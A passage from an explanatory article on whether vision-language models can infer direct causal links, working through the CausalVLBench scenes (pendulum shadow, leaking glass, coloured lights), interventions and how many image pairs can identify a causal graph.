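# Testing whether vision-language models can infer direct causal links from physical scenes and interventions

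## Direct causes, correlation and interventions

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether VLMs can work out cause and effect from a picture, usually of a small physical setup. *CausalVLBench* (Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu, 2025) is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. It uses three such setups: a pendulum and its shadow, a leaking glass of water, and a robot arm among coloured lights. In one task, for each pair of quantities in a scene, the model must answer Yes or No to the question "Does [variable A] directly cause [variable B] to change?"

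Both "cause" and "directly" have technical meanings in that question, and a model can answer it correctly without using the picture. The pendulum example is enough to show why.

### A correlation without a causal link

In one example scene, a pendulum hangs in front of a lamp and casts a shadow on the ground. The scene has four causal variables, which are properties that can take different values: pendulum angle, light position, shadow length and shadow position.

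If we take a thousand pictures with the pendulum and the lamp in random places and measure the shadow in each, its length and position vary together. Knowing one helps in guessing the other, but neither causes the other. The lamp's position is a common cause of both. When the lamp sinks towards one side, the shadow lengthens and moves away at the same time. The pendulum's angle is also a common cause of the two shadow variables.

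The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed as a general principle that if two variables correlate, either one causes the other or some third variable causes both. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with data in which countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person (a correlation of 0.79). A third variable, national wealth, is a more likely explanation than an effect of chocolate on winning Nobel prizes.

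A causal graph records such relations as a diagram, with variables as nodes and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the pendulum graph, pendulum angle and light position each have one arrow to shadow length and one to shadow position. These are the only four arrows, so none joins the two shadow variables. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are all the variables one can reach from it by following one or more arrows.

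The graph leaves out how strongly, or in what way, an effect depends on its parents. A structural causal model adds this. It has one equation for each variable:

Zᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Zᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Zᵢ is the variable, fᵢ is the rule that produces its value, and Uᵢ is noise, which stands for every influence from outside the model. For the pendulum the equations are:

- pendulum angle = U₁
- light position = U₂
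- shadow length = f₃(pendulum angle, light position)
- shadow position = f₄(pendulum angle, light position)

The last two have no noise term because the program that generates the pictures picks the angle and the light position at random and then calculates the shadow exactly.

### Setting a variable from outside

An equation in a structural causal model summarizes data and also implies what would happen if somebody interfered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention on a variable as a change that overrides the variable's normal equation and leaves all the other equations alone. Its example is a gas grill. Normally the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, but if someone poured kerosene into the grill and lit it with a match, the flame would no longer depend on the gas. In the graph, this intervention removes the arrows into the flame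 but keeps the arrows out of it, so the meat still cooks.

The notation for setting variable X to the value x in this way is do(X = x). If someone moves the lamp, which is do(light position = left), the equations for both shadow variables still hold, and both shadow variables respond. Setting the shadow length is harder to do in a real room, but easy for a program that draws the scene: it overwrites the calculated length with, say, 10. The equation for shadow position does not contain shadow length, so the position stays where it was. In terms of probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

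P(shadow position | shadow length = 10) ≠ P(shadow position)

P(shadow position | do(shadow length = 10)) = P(shadow position)

Observing a shadow of length 10 gives evidence about the lamp and the pendulum, and through them about the shadow's position. If an intervention sets the length to 10 instead, the length carries no information about the lamp or the pendulum. A test of causal inference has to distinguish these two cases, which correlation alone cannot do.

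### Why "direct" depends on the list of variables

One variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first can change the second while every other variable on the list stays fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the change only has to make a difference for some setting of the other variables, so a causal graph can have an arrow between two variables even if the change has no effect at other settings. In the pendulum dataset, for instance, the shadow has a minimum length, and when the shadow is that short, a small swing of the pendulum may not change its length.

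The phrase "on the list" matters. With the four variables above, light position is a direct cause of shadow length. Suppose that someone adds a fifth variable, the angle at which the light rays arrive. The lamp affects the shadow only through this angle, so the graph now contains the chain

light position → ray angle → shadow length

If the ray angle is held fixed, perhaps with an adjustable mirror, moving the lamp no longer changes the shadow. Adding the ray angle as a fifth variable therefore makes light position an indirect cause of shadow length. Shadow length is still a descendant of light position, but there is no longer an arrow between them, even though the lamp, the pendulum and the laws of optics haven't changed. The ray angle is a reasonable variable to add, since the program that generates the pendulum pictures converts the light position into an angle before it calculates the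 shadow.

Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are listed, and it is more practical to state the list than to require the most detailed one possible. Nearly every process has finer steps inside it, so under that requirement hardly any everyday causal claim would count as direct. The prompt in CausalVLBench names its four variables before posing the question. If a model answered that light position does not directly cause shadow length because the light rays come in between, it would be wrong under that list but right under a longer one that included the rays.

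### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a system into three levels, and much of the literature on AI and causality uses his scheme. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches the levels to seeing, doing and imagining.

Questions at the first level, association, are about which things tend to occur together. For example, if a shadow is long, where does it probably lie? A large enough collection of pictures is sufficient to answer this, without any knowledge of causes.

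The second level is intervention, which covers questions such as *If someone moves the lamp to the left, how long will the shadow be?* The direction of the causal arrows matters here because the question is about a change to the system.

Counterfactual questions make up the third level. An example is *The lamp was on the right and the shadow was long; how long would the shadow have been if the lamp had been overhead?* This resembles the previous question, but *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the two by time, with interventional questions typically about the future and counterfactual ones about something that has already happened. To answer the counterfactual question, one first uses the observed lamp and shadow to work out the pendulum's angle at that moment, then keeps that angle and recalculates the shadow's length with the lamp overhead. The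 interventional question includes no past event from which to work out the angle, so unless the angle is specified, the answer is a spread of lengths over all the angles the pendulum might have.

Information from a lower level does not, in general, answer questions at a higher one. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot tell from past sales alone, because customers may behave differently at the new price. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels (the Causal Hierarchy Theorem). If a researcher has measured only the length and position of a thousand shadows, the correlation is consistent with length causing position, position causing length, or something unmeasured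 causing both.

The theorem is about what data alone can establish. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that someone who already knows the mechanisms, as physicists do for Newtonian systems, can calculate any causal answer from them. Anyone who knows how shadows work can draw the pendulum graph without data, and a model trained on textbooks may be in a similar position.

### From an image to a Yes or No

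Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between the two. The encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). The connector converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process along with words. In many designs, the image becomes a sequence of tokens, the small units in which a language model handles text. The number of tokens per image varies by model. For example, OpenFlamingo uses 64 and Qwen-VL-Chat uses 256. The language model then generates its answer one token at a time, based on the image and the question. LLaVA-OneVision, one of the models that Komanduri and colleagues tested, connects the vision encoder SigLIP to the language model Qwen-2 through two neural-network layers.

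The language model has already trained on plenty of text about lamps and shadows before it processes any pendulum picture. The CausalVLBench prompt also mentions a light source, a pendulum and the pendulum's shadow, so a person could answer most of the questions correctly without the picture. If a model answers Yes to "Does light position directly cause shadow length to change?", the answer alone does not show whether the model relied on the image, on the words of the prompt combined with remembered physics, or on both.

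Sometimes it is easy to see that a model's answers don't depend on the image. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, showed five early VLMs pictures of block towers and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how responsible one block was for the stability of the others. Two of the models answered 100 for every picture, and another two always answered 50. A model that relies on remembered physics instead of the image is harder to detect, because its answers tend to be right.

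### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević and colleagues made the best-known case that language models recall causal facts rather than infer them. They start from the puzzle that models trained on text, not physical measurements, answer some causal questions correctly, even though the Causal Hierarchy Theorem appears to rule out causal conclusions from any amount of purely observational data.

Their explanation is that text can contain causal conclusions that people have already drawn. For example, someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by collecting measurements from many cities and mountains and applying a statistical method that infers the direction of causation, or by reading the Wikipedia article. A language model learns it the second way. In its training data, the question "Does altitude cause temperature?" correlates with sentences that give the answer, and learning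 that correlation is an ordinary first-level task.

The formal version uses what the paper calls a meta structural causal model, whose variables are facts about another causal model. One variable might be the whole pendulum graph, for example, and merely observing it is enough to answer interventional questions about the pendulum. The conjecture is that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and stating it was the answer that minimised training error. This is why the title calls the models "parrots".

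Zečević and colleagues did not prove this conjecture, but they listed three requirements for a proof: identifying the meta model behind the training text, showing that the causal facts are the best answers under the training objective, and showing that language models give those answers. They considered the first two close to infeasible and tested the third. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 scored 61% and two other models of its generation scored below 20%. The later GPT-4 scored about 92%, but the questions may have been in its training data, since an earlier version of the paper was already online. The low scores are weak evidence for the conjecture, because a model could give the same wrong answers whether it failed to recite causal facts or failed to reason about them.

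One of the paper's own experiments provides some evidence against the strong form of the claim. It asked models whether the first item in a short causal chain caused the last. Some chains used nonsense words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 answered all of these questions correctly when the prompt included a few worked examples. It cannot have recalled facts about the nonsense words, but it could have copied a pattern of reasoning from the examples, and the paper warns that such prompts make copying and understanding hard to tell apart. Even so, applying a copied pattern to new terms is more than reciting a stored fact.

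The argument has another limit, which matters more for pictures. Recalled knowledge can be true, and a true causal fact is useful wherever it came from. Zečević and colleagues accept this. Their definition of a correct causal answer does not depend on its source, and they recommend language models as a "head start" for learning and inference. People also recall that it is colder at the top of a mountain without consulting measurements. Recall becomes a problem when the remembered text was false, or when the system at hand follows a rule that nobody has written down.

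The study also covered only text and left image-based models for later work. A VLM can receive evidence that no training text contained, such as two pictures of a particular setup, taken before and after someone changed something. Because that evidence comes from an intervention, the theorem's limit on what can be inferred from purely observational data does not settle what a model could learn from it. How much a single pair of pictures can reveal is a separate question.

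In principle, the way to test whether a VLM's answer depends on the images is to change the picture so that a different answer becomes correct and see whether the model's answer changes too. The pendulum questions do not allow this, because the same four arrows are correct for every picture in the set.

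## The pendulum, the water glass and the coloured lights

Komanduri and colleagues took their three scenes from other researchers' datasets for causal representation learning, a field where researchers train a model on thousands of images to recover the causal variables behind them, and often the causal graph too. The pendulum and the water glass come from *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), and the coloured lights from *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022).

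A computer program generated all the pictures, so the true graph records which values the program uses to calculate which others. This makes the answer key exact, but the key describes the program, which does not always match a real lamp or glass of water.

### The pendulum and its shadow

Each image in the Pendulum dataset is a flat drawing of a rod hanging from a fixed point, a light above it and a shadow on the ground. The program picks the pendulum angle (between −45 and 45) and the light position (between 60 and 145) independently and at random. It then calculates the shadow with these equations, as Komanduri and colleagues print them:

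- θ = pendulum angle × π/200
- φ = light position × π/200
- shadow length = max(3, |9.5 cos θ / tan φ + 9.5 sin θ|)
- shadow position = (−11 + 4.75 cos θ) / tan φ + (10 + 4.75 sin θ)

Because of the factor π/200, a right angle is 100 units rather than 90 degrees. The rod hangs straight down at a pendulum angle of 0, and the light is directly overhead at a light position of 100. A light position of 60 puts the light on the right, 54 degrees above the horizontal.

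The equations follow from simple geometry. A rod of length 9.5 hangs from a point 11 units above the ground, at horizontal position 10. Light rays passing through the two ends of the rod hit the ground at two points. The shadow length is the distance between these points, and the shadow position is their midpoint. The "max(3, …)" keeps the shadow at least 3 units long.

Suppose that the light is at 60 and the rod hangs straight down. The two rays reach the ground at 2.0 and 8.9, so the shadow is 6.9 long and its midpoint is at 5.5. If someone then swings the rod to 40, towards the light, the ray through the fixed end still lands at 2.0, but the ray through the free end lands at 13.2. The shadow grows to 11.2 and its midpoint moves to 7.6, while the light stays at 60. The table gives these two cases and four others.

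| Pendulum angle | Light position | Shadow length | Shadow position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| −40 | 60 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 100 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 100 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| −40 | 100 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

Comparing rows with the same light position shows the effect of the pendulum, and comparing rows with the same pendulum angle shows the effect of the light. The pendulum and the light each affect both shadow variables, which matches the four arrows of the true graph.

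Some changes do not reveal every arrow, though. In the last two rows the light is overhead and the rod swings from one side to the other. The shadow moves by 5.6 units but has the same length in both pictures. In the third row the rod points along the light rays, so its shadow would be a single dot, but the program draws it at the minimum length.

The equations use the same angle φ for both ends of the rod, as if the rays were parallel. This works for sunlight, but rays from a nearby lamp spread out. The simplification changes the size of the shadow but not the arrows in the causal graph. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning*, treat parallel and spreading rays as different causal mechanisms and built a separate dataset for each.

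### Changing a shadow directly

So far the changes have been to causes. An intervention can also set an effect, and then the pendulum picture looks wrong.

In the first row of the table, the rod hangs straight down and the light is at 60, so the shadow should stretch from 2.0 to 8.9. An intervention that sets the shadow length to 3 and leaves the shadow's position unchanged produces a shadow from 4.0 to 7.0. The rod and the light have not moved, and a real rod and light in those places could not cast that shadow. The intervention cuts the arrows into shadow length, which appears in the picture as a mismatch between the shadow and the rod and light that should explain it.

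Yang and colleagues wanted their model to be able to produce such pictures, including one of a pendulum and a light with no shadow. They count this as a strength because a model that can draw it has learned the shadow as a separate part of the scene, which one can change without changing its causes.

If a shadow doesn't match the lamp and the rod, a viewer can infer that something else set it. But this requires estimating angles and lengths fairly precisely, and it works only because the shadow equations have no noise term. The other two scenes differ in this respect.

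### The leaking glass

The Water Flow dataset shows a glass of water with a red ball in it. A jet of water escapes through a hole in the right side of the glass. The four variables are ball size, hole position, water level and water flow. The true graph has three arrows: ball size → water level, water level → water flow and hole position → water flow.

*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025), which reuses the dataset, names the two physical laws behind it. Archimedes' principle explains why the water level rises when the ball is submerged, since the ball pushes aside its own volume of water. Torricelli's law explains why the jet's speed at the hole grows with the square root of the height of water above it.

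The first three equations, again from Komanduri and colleagues, are straightforward:

- ball size = r/30, where r is a whole number from 5 to 34
- hole position = k/3, where k is a whole number from 6 to 14
- water level = (ball size)³ + w/10, where w is a whole number from 10 to 39

The number w is the amount of water in the glass before the ball went in. It varies from picture to picture but isn't one of the four listed variables, so it is the noise term for water level in the structural causal model.

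Because the water level depends on the cube of the ball size, changes in the size of a small ball have little visible effect. With w = 30, doubling the ball size from 0.5 to 1 raises the water level from 3.13 to 4.0, which is easy to notice. Doubling it from 1/6 to 1/3 raises the level only from 3.005 to 3.037. Ball size directly affects water level in both cases, but in the second a viewer would see the ball grow without seeing the water rise.

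The equation for water flow has a problem. Komanduri and colleagues print it as

u₄ = √(2 · 0.98 · h_w · (u₃ − 0.5))

where u₄ is the water flow and u₃ is the water level. They do not define h_w. The hole position, u₂, is missing altogether, although the graph has an arrow from it to water flow.

In the original paper, Yang and colleagues give no equation for the flow. They say only that they generate it "according to the Parabola law", which is the curved path of a falling jet. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) describes the dataset in almost the same words but numbers the variables differently, with u₂ as the water height and u₃ as the hole position. If the equation was written with that numbering, the term (u₃ − 0.5) is the height of the hole above some base line, and h_w is probably the height of the water above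 the hole.

This reading makes physical sense. Water leaves the hole at speed √(2gh), where h is the height of water above the hole and g is the acceleration due to gravity, and takes √(2d/g) to fall a distance d to the ground. Multiplying the two gives the jet's landing distance, 2√(h·d). The printed equation has the same form, with 1.4 in place of 2. The reading also fits one of the benchmark's prompts, in which "left" means close to the glass and "right" means far from it. So it is most likely that water flow measures how far the jet reaches and that u₃ stands for the missing hole position. This is a reconstruction, since the original has no equation to compare it with.

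On that reading, if the hole in the worked example is at 2.0, enlarging the ball from 0.5 to 1 raises the height of water above the hole from 1.13 to 2.0 and increases the jet's reach from about 1.8 to 2.4. The ball affects the jet only through the water level. If someone removed just enough water to keep the level at 3.13, the larger ball would make no difference to the jet. Ball size is therefore an indirect cause of water flow, and the correct answer to "Does ball size directly cause water flow to change?" is No. The question's prompt makes this answer harder to reach than it should be, because it introduces the ball as something that affects both the water level and the flow.

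In a real glass, the water flow also affects the water level over time, because the level drops as water escapes. In *Pin-Hole Water Flow from Cylindrical Bottles*, an experimental test of Torricelli's law, the water height and the speed of the jet both change as the bottle empties. The graph has no arrow from water flow to water level because the program behind the dataset draws a single moment and calculates the level before the flow. Someone who answered Yes when asked whether flow affects level, thinking of a glass draining for a minute, would be marked wrong even though their physics was correct.

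If someone intervenes on an effect by setting the water level directly, the jet changes and the ball does not. The *Supplementary Material of CausalVAE* (Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports this as one of the checks on the trained model. Setting the water height left the ball's size unchanged, whereas in a comparison model without a causal layer the ball changed as well. Unlike the altered shadow, a glass with a directly altered level usually looks normal, because the viewer cannot see how much water was there before the ball went in.

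Yang and colleagues also added a little random noise to the strength of gravity, so the same water level and hole do not always give exactly the same jet. The equation printed in CausalVLBench has a fixed value of 0.98 for gravity and no noise.

### The coloured lights

Brehmer and colleagues at Qualcomm created the Causal Circuit dataset because the causal links in an earlier image dataset felt "rather ad-hoc" to them. They wanted a scene with more intuitive causes and effects. The scene shows a robot finger above three buttons on an arc, one each for a red, a green and a blue light. The four variables are the robot arm's position along the arc and the brightness of each light.

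The graph has five arrows. Three run from the robot arm to the three lights, because the arm presses the buttons. The other two run from the green and blue lights to the red light.

To make a picture, the program picks an arm position at random and lowers the finger in a physics simulator. The simulator then works out how far each button is pressed, from 0 (not touched) to 1 (touched in the centre). Call this value b. The typical brightness v of the green light, and likewise of the blue one, depends only on the light's own button:

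v = 0.2 + 0.6 × b

For the red light, the other two lights count as well as the red button:

v = 0.2 + 0.6 × clip(b + green + blue, 0, 1)

Here "green" and "blue" are the actual brightnesses of those lights, and "clip" limits the sum to between 0 and 1. The program then draws each light's actual brightness at random from a Beta distribution with parameters 5v and 5(1 − v), a bell-like or sloping curve between 0 and 1 whose average is v.

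The brightness of the lights varies considerably at random. When nothing touches the green button, the green light has an average brightness of 0.2, but it is brighter than 0.5 about one time in sixteen. When the button is fully pressed, the average is 0.8, but the light stays below 0.5 about as often. The red light is less predictable because it also varies with the other two. When the arm touches nothing, the faint glow of the green and blue lights raises red to an average of about 0.44. Pressing the green button fully raises that average to about 0.75, even though the finger is not touching the red button.

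Three of the five arrows in Causal Circuit are fairly familiar, because a person could guess that pressing a button turns on the light of the same colour. The arrows from the green and blue lights to the red one are an invented rule that physics doesn't require. Brehmer and colleagues could just as well have wired the circuit so that red activated green, and a picture with both lights on would look the same. Knowledge of lamps, buttons and robots doesn't help with these two arrows, which makes Causal Circuit the most informative of the three scenes for separating evidence from prior knowledge.

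The benchmark's wording makes the rule slightly unclear. In the two tasks where the prompt includes the causal rules, the wording is that the green or blue light "can indirectly activate" the red light. But in the equations, the formula for red includes the brightness of green and blue with no intermediate variable, so both are direct causes by the usual definition.

The noise also affects how interventions look. If someone sets the green light to full brightness while the arm is elsewhere, the red light will probably brighten too, and the arm will not move. The resulting picture is unusual but, unlike the altered shadow, possible without an intervention, because the green light sometimes comes on without a press.

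With this much randomness, two separately drawn pictures would differ in all their lights even if nobody had intervened. To prevent this, the program draws a new random value only for the variable it intervenes on and recalculates the others with their noise unchanged, according to Qualcomm's *Causal Circuit Dataset*, the download page for the images. Any difference between the two pictures therefore comes from the intervention. If the arm moves from the blue button to an empty part of the arc, for example, the green light keeps exactly the same brightness. The training set contains 100,000 such before-and-after pairs, including some in which nothing was changed.

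### What the benchmark changed

Komanduri and colleagues kept only the circuit images in which the lights match the graph, for example with the arm over the green button and both the green and red lights on. About 5,000 images remained. The 2023 paper on independent causal mechanisms had also used a filtered version, but a larger one, with roughly 35,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

The filter has a good reason behind it. If the arm is pressing the green button but the green light is dark, a model that relies on the picture could be marked wrong. But the filter also makes the circuit look more reliable than its equations specify, because the remaining pictures no longer show how often a pressed button fails to light its lamp. The selection also relies on the same graph that the model is supposed to infer.

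For the other two scenes, Komanduri and colleagues generated new before-and-after pairs because the original datasets, of about 7,000 pendulum and 8,000 water images, contained only single pictures. These images are 96 × 96 pixels, while the circuit images are 512 × 512. According to the equations, the pendulum's shadow can fall anywhere from about 1 to 19 on the horizontal scale. If the whole range fits into the picture, one unit is at most about five pixels wide. The swing from 0 to 40 in the worked example then lengthens the shadow by about 20 pixels and shifts its midpoint by about 10. Those changes are visible, but a swing a quarter as large would be much harder to measure.

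The last change was to turn numbers into words. In the task where a model predicts the variables' values after an intervention, the pendulum angle is "left", "center" or "right", the shadow length is "short", "medium" or "long", and a light is "on" or "off". The model doesn't have to estimate a length such as 11.2, but the words hide small effects. If the three words for shadow length each covered a third of the range, then swinging the rod from 0 to 40 with the light at 60 would change the shadow from "medium" to "long". Swinging it from 0 to 10 would lengthen the shadow by a fifth, from 6.9 to 8.3, but the word would still be "medium", so a model that predicted no change would be marked correct.

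Researchers who work with these datasets have criticised them as too easy. Zhu and colleagues object that four variables allow only simple graphs, and that Pendulum and Water Flow have no nuisance factors, meaning features that vary without any causal connection to the rest. Their own shadow scenes have seven or eight factors, including the object's colour, which is a nuisance factor. Later collections such as *CAUSAL 3D* (2025) moved to three-dimensional scenes. The criticism concerns the training of specialised models, but it also applies to VLMs. Everything that visibly varies in a pendulum picture is one of the four variables in the prompt, so the task doesn't test whether a model can identify irrelevant differences between two pictures.

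## What one image or one image pair can reveal

One way to find out where a model's correct answers come from is to work out the most that the pictures could reveal. A viewer who could read the exact value of every variable in a picture but knew no physics would treat "light" and "shadow" as arbitrary labels. If a model gives correct answers that this viewer could only have guessed, it must have used something besides the pictures.

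### A single image

For each scene, Komanduri and colleagues ask 12 Yes/No questions, one for every ordered pair of the four variables. There are 543 possible graphs over four variables in which no path of arrows leads back to its start, and a perfect set of answers identifies one of them.

A single picture alone can't identify the causal graph, because it doesn't show how one variable changes when another does. A viewer can read four values from a pendulum picture, for example a pendulum angle of 0, a light position of 60, a shadow length of 6.9 and a shadow position of 5.5. All 543 graphs fit these values. The graph without arrows fits if each variable got its value independently of the others. A graph in which shadow length affects light position also fits, with any equation that gives a light position of 60 when the shadow length is 6.9.

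Two of the models that Komanduri and colleagues tested nevertheless gave the complete pendulum graph from one image. They must have relied on prior knowledge or on the prompt, which mentions "the pendulum's shadow". The Causal Circuit prompt also mentions the robot arm and "the resulting lighting", which suggests that the lights depend on the arm, but it doesn't suggest that the green or blue light affects the red one.

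Prior knowledge can also make a single picture informative. Suppose a viewer already knows that each button turns on the light of its own colour, and sees the arm on the green button with both the green and the red light on. Something other than the red button probably turned on the red light. The cause could be the green light or a second wire from the green button, so the picture narrows down the possible causal graphs but doesn't determine which one is right.

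Many images can reveal more about causal links than one image can, even if nobody intervenes. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, start from an older theorem about which causal graphs can be told apart using data collected without interventions. Two graphs are indistinguishable if they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a place where arrows from two variables meet at a third and no arrow joins the first two.

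In the leaking glass, the arrows from water level and hole position meet at water flow, and no arrow joins level and hole. This pattern is a v-structure, so enough pictures would reveal the direction of both arrows. The arrow from ball size to water level is not part of a v-structure, and reversing it doesn't create one. Unless the viewer assumes something about the form of the equations, no number of pictures of untouched glasses would show whether larger balls raise the water or higher water enlarges the ball.

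### One before-and-after pair

Now suppose that the viewer sees two pictures. The lamp stays at 60 while the rod swings from 0 to 40, the shadow grows from 6.9 to 11.2 and its position moves from 5.5 to 7.6. The viewer also learns that someone set the pendulum angle, which is do(pendulum angle = 40). Both shadow variables must then be descendants of the angle. Five arrangements of arrows among these three variables fit the pair:

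- angle → length and angle → position
- angle → length → position
- angle → position → length
- angle → length → position, plus angle → position
- angle → position → length, plus angle → length

The lamp did not move, so the viewer concludes that it isn't a descendant of any of the other three. It could still be a cause of any of them, including the pendulum angle, because the intervention would have cut any arrow from the lamp to the angle. The lamp therefore has eight possible sets of direct effects in each of the five arrangements, which gives 40 graphs in total.

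The pair leaves 40 of the 543 possible graphs, which is enough to answer only five of the 12 questions, all with No. Pendulum angle, shadow length and shadow position do not cause light position, and neither shadow variable causes pendulum angle. The pair does not yet establish any of the four true arrows.

The pairs in CausalVLBench come with less information than this. The prompt states that one variable "is initially changed" and that others may have changed as a result, but it doesn't name the intervention target. The viewer would then have to consider whether someone lengthened the shadow and the rod moved in response. A person would rule this out immediately, but only because they know that shadows do not move rods. If it isn't ruled out, 120 graphs remain and the viewer can answer only three questions.

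Some pairs reveal more because a variable that stays the same cannot have passed on an effect. With the lamp fixed overhead, swinging the pendulum from −40 to 40 moves the shadow without changing its length. Neither the lamp nor the shadow's length can have passed on the effect, so the pendulum angle must be a direct cause of the shadow's position. When the robot arm moves from an empty part of the arc to the red button, the red light brightens while the green and blue lights stay the same, so the arm must directly affect the red light. Both inferences require that nothing outside the list of variables changed between the two pictures.

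### One pair for every variable

If the viewer gets one pair for each variable in the pendulum scene and knows the target each time, the results are as follows.

| Variable set from outside | Other variables that change |
|---|---|
| Pendulum angle | Shadow length, shadow position |
| Light position | Shadow length, shadow position |
| Shadow length | None |
| Shadow position | None |

These four image pairs determine the causal graph. Neither shadow variable affects any other variable, so neither can transmit an effect to the other. The pendulum angle and the light position also do not affect each other. Each of the four effects in the table must therefore be direct. The last two rows matter as much as the first two, although they require images that a real lamp and rod could not produce.

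The same procedure does not quite work for the water glass. Changing the ball size changes the water level and the water flow, while changing either the level or the hole position changes only the flow. The viewer can infer the three true arrows but cannot tell whether a fourth runs directly from ball size to water flow, because the ball already affects the flow through the water level.

*Learning Causal Bayes Networks Using Interventional Path Queries in Polynomial Time* (Bello and Honorio, 2017) describes this limit for graphs in general. In the paper, a path query is a test of whether any chain of arrows leads from one variable to another, which one can answer by setting the first variable and observing the second. Path queries can recover only a graph's transitive reduction, which leaves out any arrow that duplicates a longer path. The paper's three-variable example has the same structure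 as ball, level and flow.

To find the missing arrows, Bello and Honorio set several variables at once, holding the known direct causes of the effect fixed while varying the candidate cause. In the glass, this means enlarging the ball while keeping the water level the same. If the jet changed, ball size would be a direct cause of the jet.

Each image pair in CausalVLBench starts from a change to one variable. Enlarging the ball also raises the water level, so no single pair can show that ball size is not a direct cause of water flow.

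Comparing the values in two pairs could provide the evidence. Suppose the hole is at 2.0 and one pair enlarges the ball from 0.5 to 1, which raises the water from 3.13 to 4.0. Another pair leaves the ball at 0.5 and sets the water level to 4.0 directly. The two "after" pictures then have the same water level and hole but different balls, and the jet reaches about 2.4 in both. However, the benchmark provides only one pair with each question, so a model cannot make this comparison.

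### Links that a pair can hide

These scenes often include effects that even a viewer with perfect eyesight could not see, although the viewer has so far assumed that every effect is visible.

With the lamp overhead at 100, swinging the pendulum from 0 to 10 moves the shadow's position from 10.0 to 10.7 but leaves its length at the minimum of 3. The viewer would conclude that the pendulum's angle affects the shadow's position but not its length. The length starts to change only once the angle reaches about 20.

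A large change can also hide a link. If the rod hangs straight down and the lamp moves from 60 to 140, the shadow moves from 5.5 on one side to 14.5 on the other, but its length is 6.9 in both images because the two lamp positions are mirror images.

In the water glass, the effect of changing a ball's size may be too small to see. Doubling a small ball's radius parameter r from 5 to 10 raises the water by only about 0.03 units. That rise would be less than one pixel even if the highest possible water level filled the whole height of a 96-pixel image.

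In Causal Circuit, two effects can cancel out. The red light depends on the sum of the green and blue brightnesses. If the arm moves from the green button to the blue one, green might fade from 0.8 to 0.2 while blue brightens from 0.2 to 0.8. The sum stays at 1.0, so the red light doesn't change. Bello and Honorio give a similar example, in which a variable's direct effect cancels its indirect one. They call such cases "pathological" and exclude them by assuming faithfulness, which rules out independences that the graph does not imply. Near-cancellations are not especially unusual in Causal Circuit, because a light's brightness averages 0.8 with its button pressed and 0.2 without.

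The answer key lists Yes for the direct link in the pendulum, lamp and ball examples. A model would answer correctly if it recalled the physics and ignored the pictures, but it would answer No and be marked wrong if it relied only on the pictures.

A visible change can therefore establish that one variable is a descendant of another, but seeing no change in one pair does not rule this out. If the viewer allows for effects that the pair does not show, the pair with do(pendulum angle = 40) leaves 119 possible graphs instead of 40. The same is true when another variable is held fixed. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) defines an arrow as an effect that appears for some values of the other variables. If enlarging the ball at a fixed water level had changed the jet, one pair would have proved a direct link, but an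 unchanged jet shows only that there is no direct effect at those values.

The usual remedy is to try more values and collect more data. For variables with a limited number of values, Bello and Honorio's method sets the cause to each value in turn. The number of samples it needs grows with 1/γ², where γ is the smallest effect size it must detect, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many samples.

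### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt and colleagues proved that N − 1 experiments are enough to find the causal graph over N variables if each experiment randomizes one variable. If each experiment can randomize any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. For eight variables, that is seven experiments of the first type or four of the second, and for four variables, it is three of either type.

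The pendulum needed four pairs rather than three because an "experiment" in these theorems provides much more information than a pair of pictures. The researcher sets one variable to many random values while the others continue to vary, and learns every independence relation in the resulting data. An experiment that randomizes the pendulum angle also includes many lamp positions, so it contains information about the lamp's effects that a single pair lacks because the lamp stays in one place.

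The proof also shows why setting a variable once is not always enough. Setting X and observing Y shows whether X affects Y, but it can't reveal any effect of Y on X, because the intervention cuts the arrows into X. Ruling out a link in both directions requires a second test that either randomizes Y or leaves both variables alone.

Eberhardt and colleagues assume no unmeasured common causes, no feedback loops and no selection bias. The scenes do not always meet these conditions. A real leaking glass has feedback, and the filtered Causal Circuit images are a selected sample.

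Hauser and Bühlmann's theorem covers cases with too few interventions to identify the whole graph. Two graphs that cannot be told apart by observation remain indistinguishable if deleting the arrows into each intervention target leaves the same pairs of variables joined in both. In the glass, setting the ball size would delete the arrow if the water level caused the ball size, but not if the ball size caused the water level. An experiment on the ball therefore reveals the direction of the arrow, which observing even a million untouched glasses could not do. The criterion requires at least one experiment in which each variable is not intervened on, though this can be a different experiment for each variable.

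Hauser and Bühlmann also assume that every combination of values has a positive probability density. They conjecture that their criterion holds more widely, but the pendulum shows why noise matters. Its program calculates the shadow exactly, so most combinations never occur. Suppose that someone replaced the equation for shadow position with

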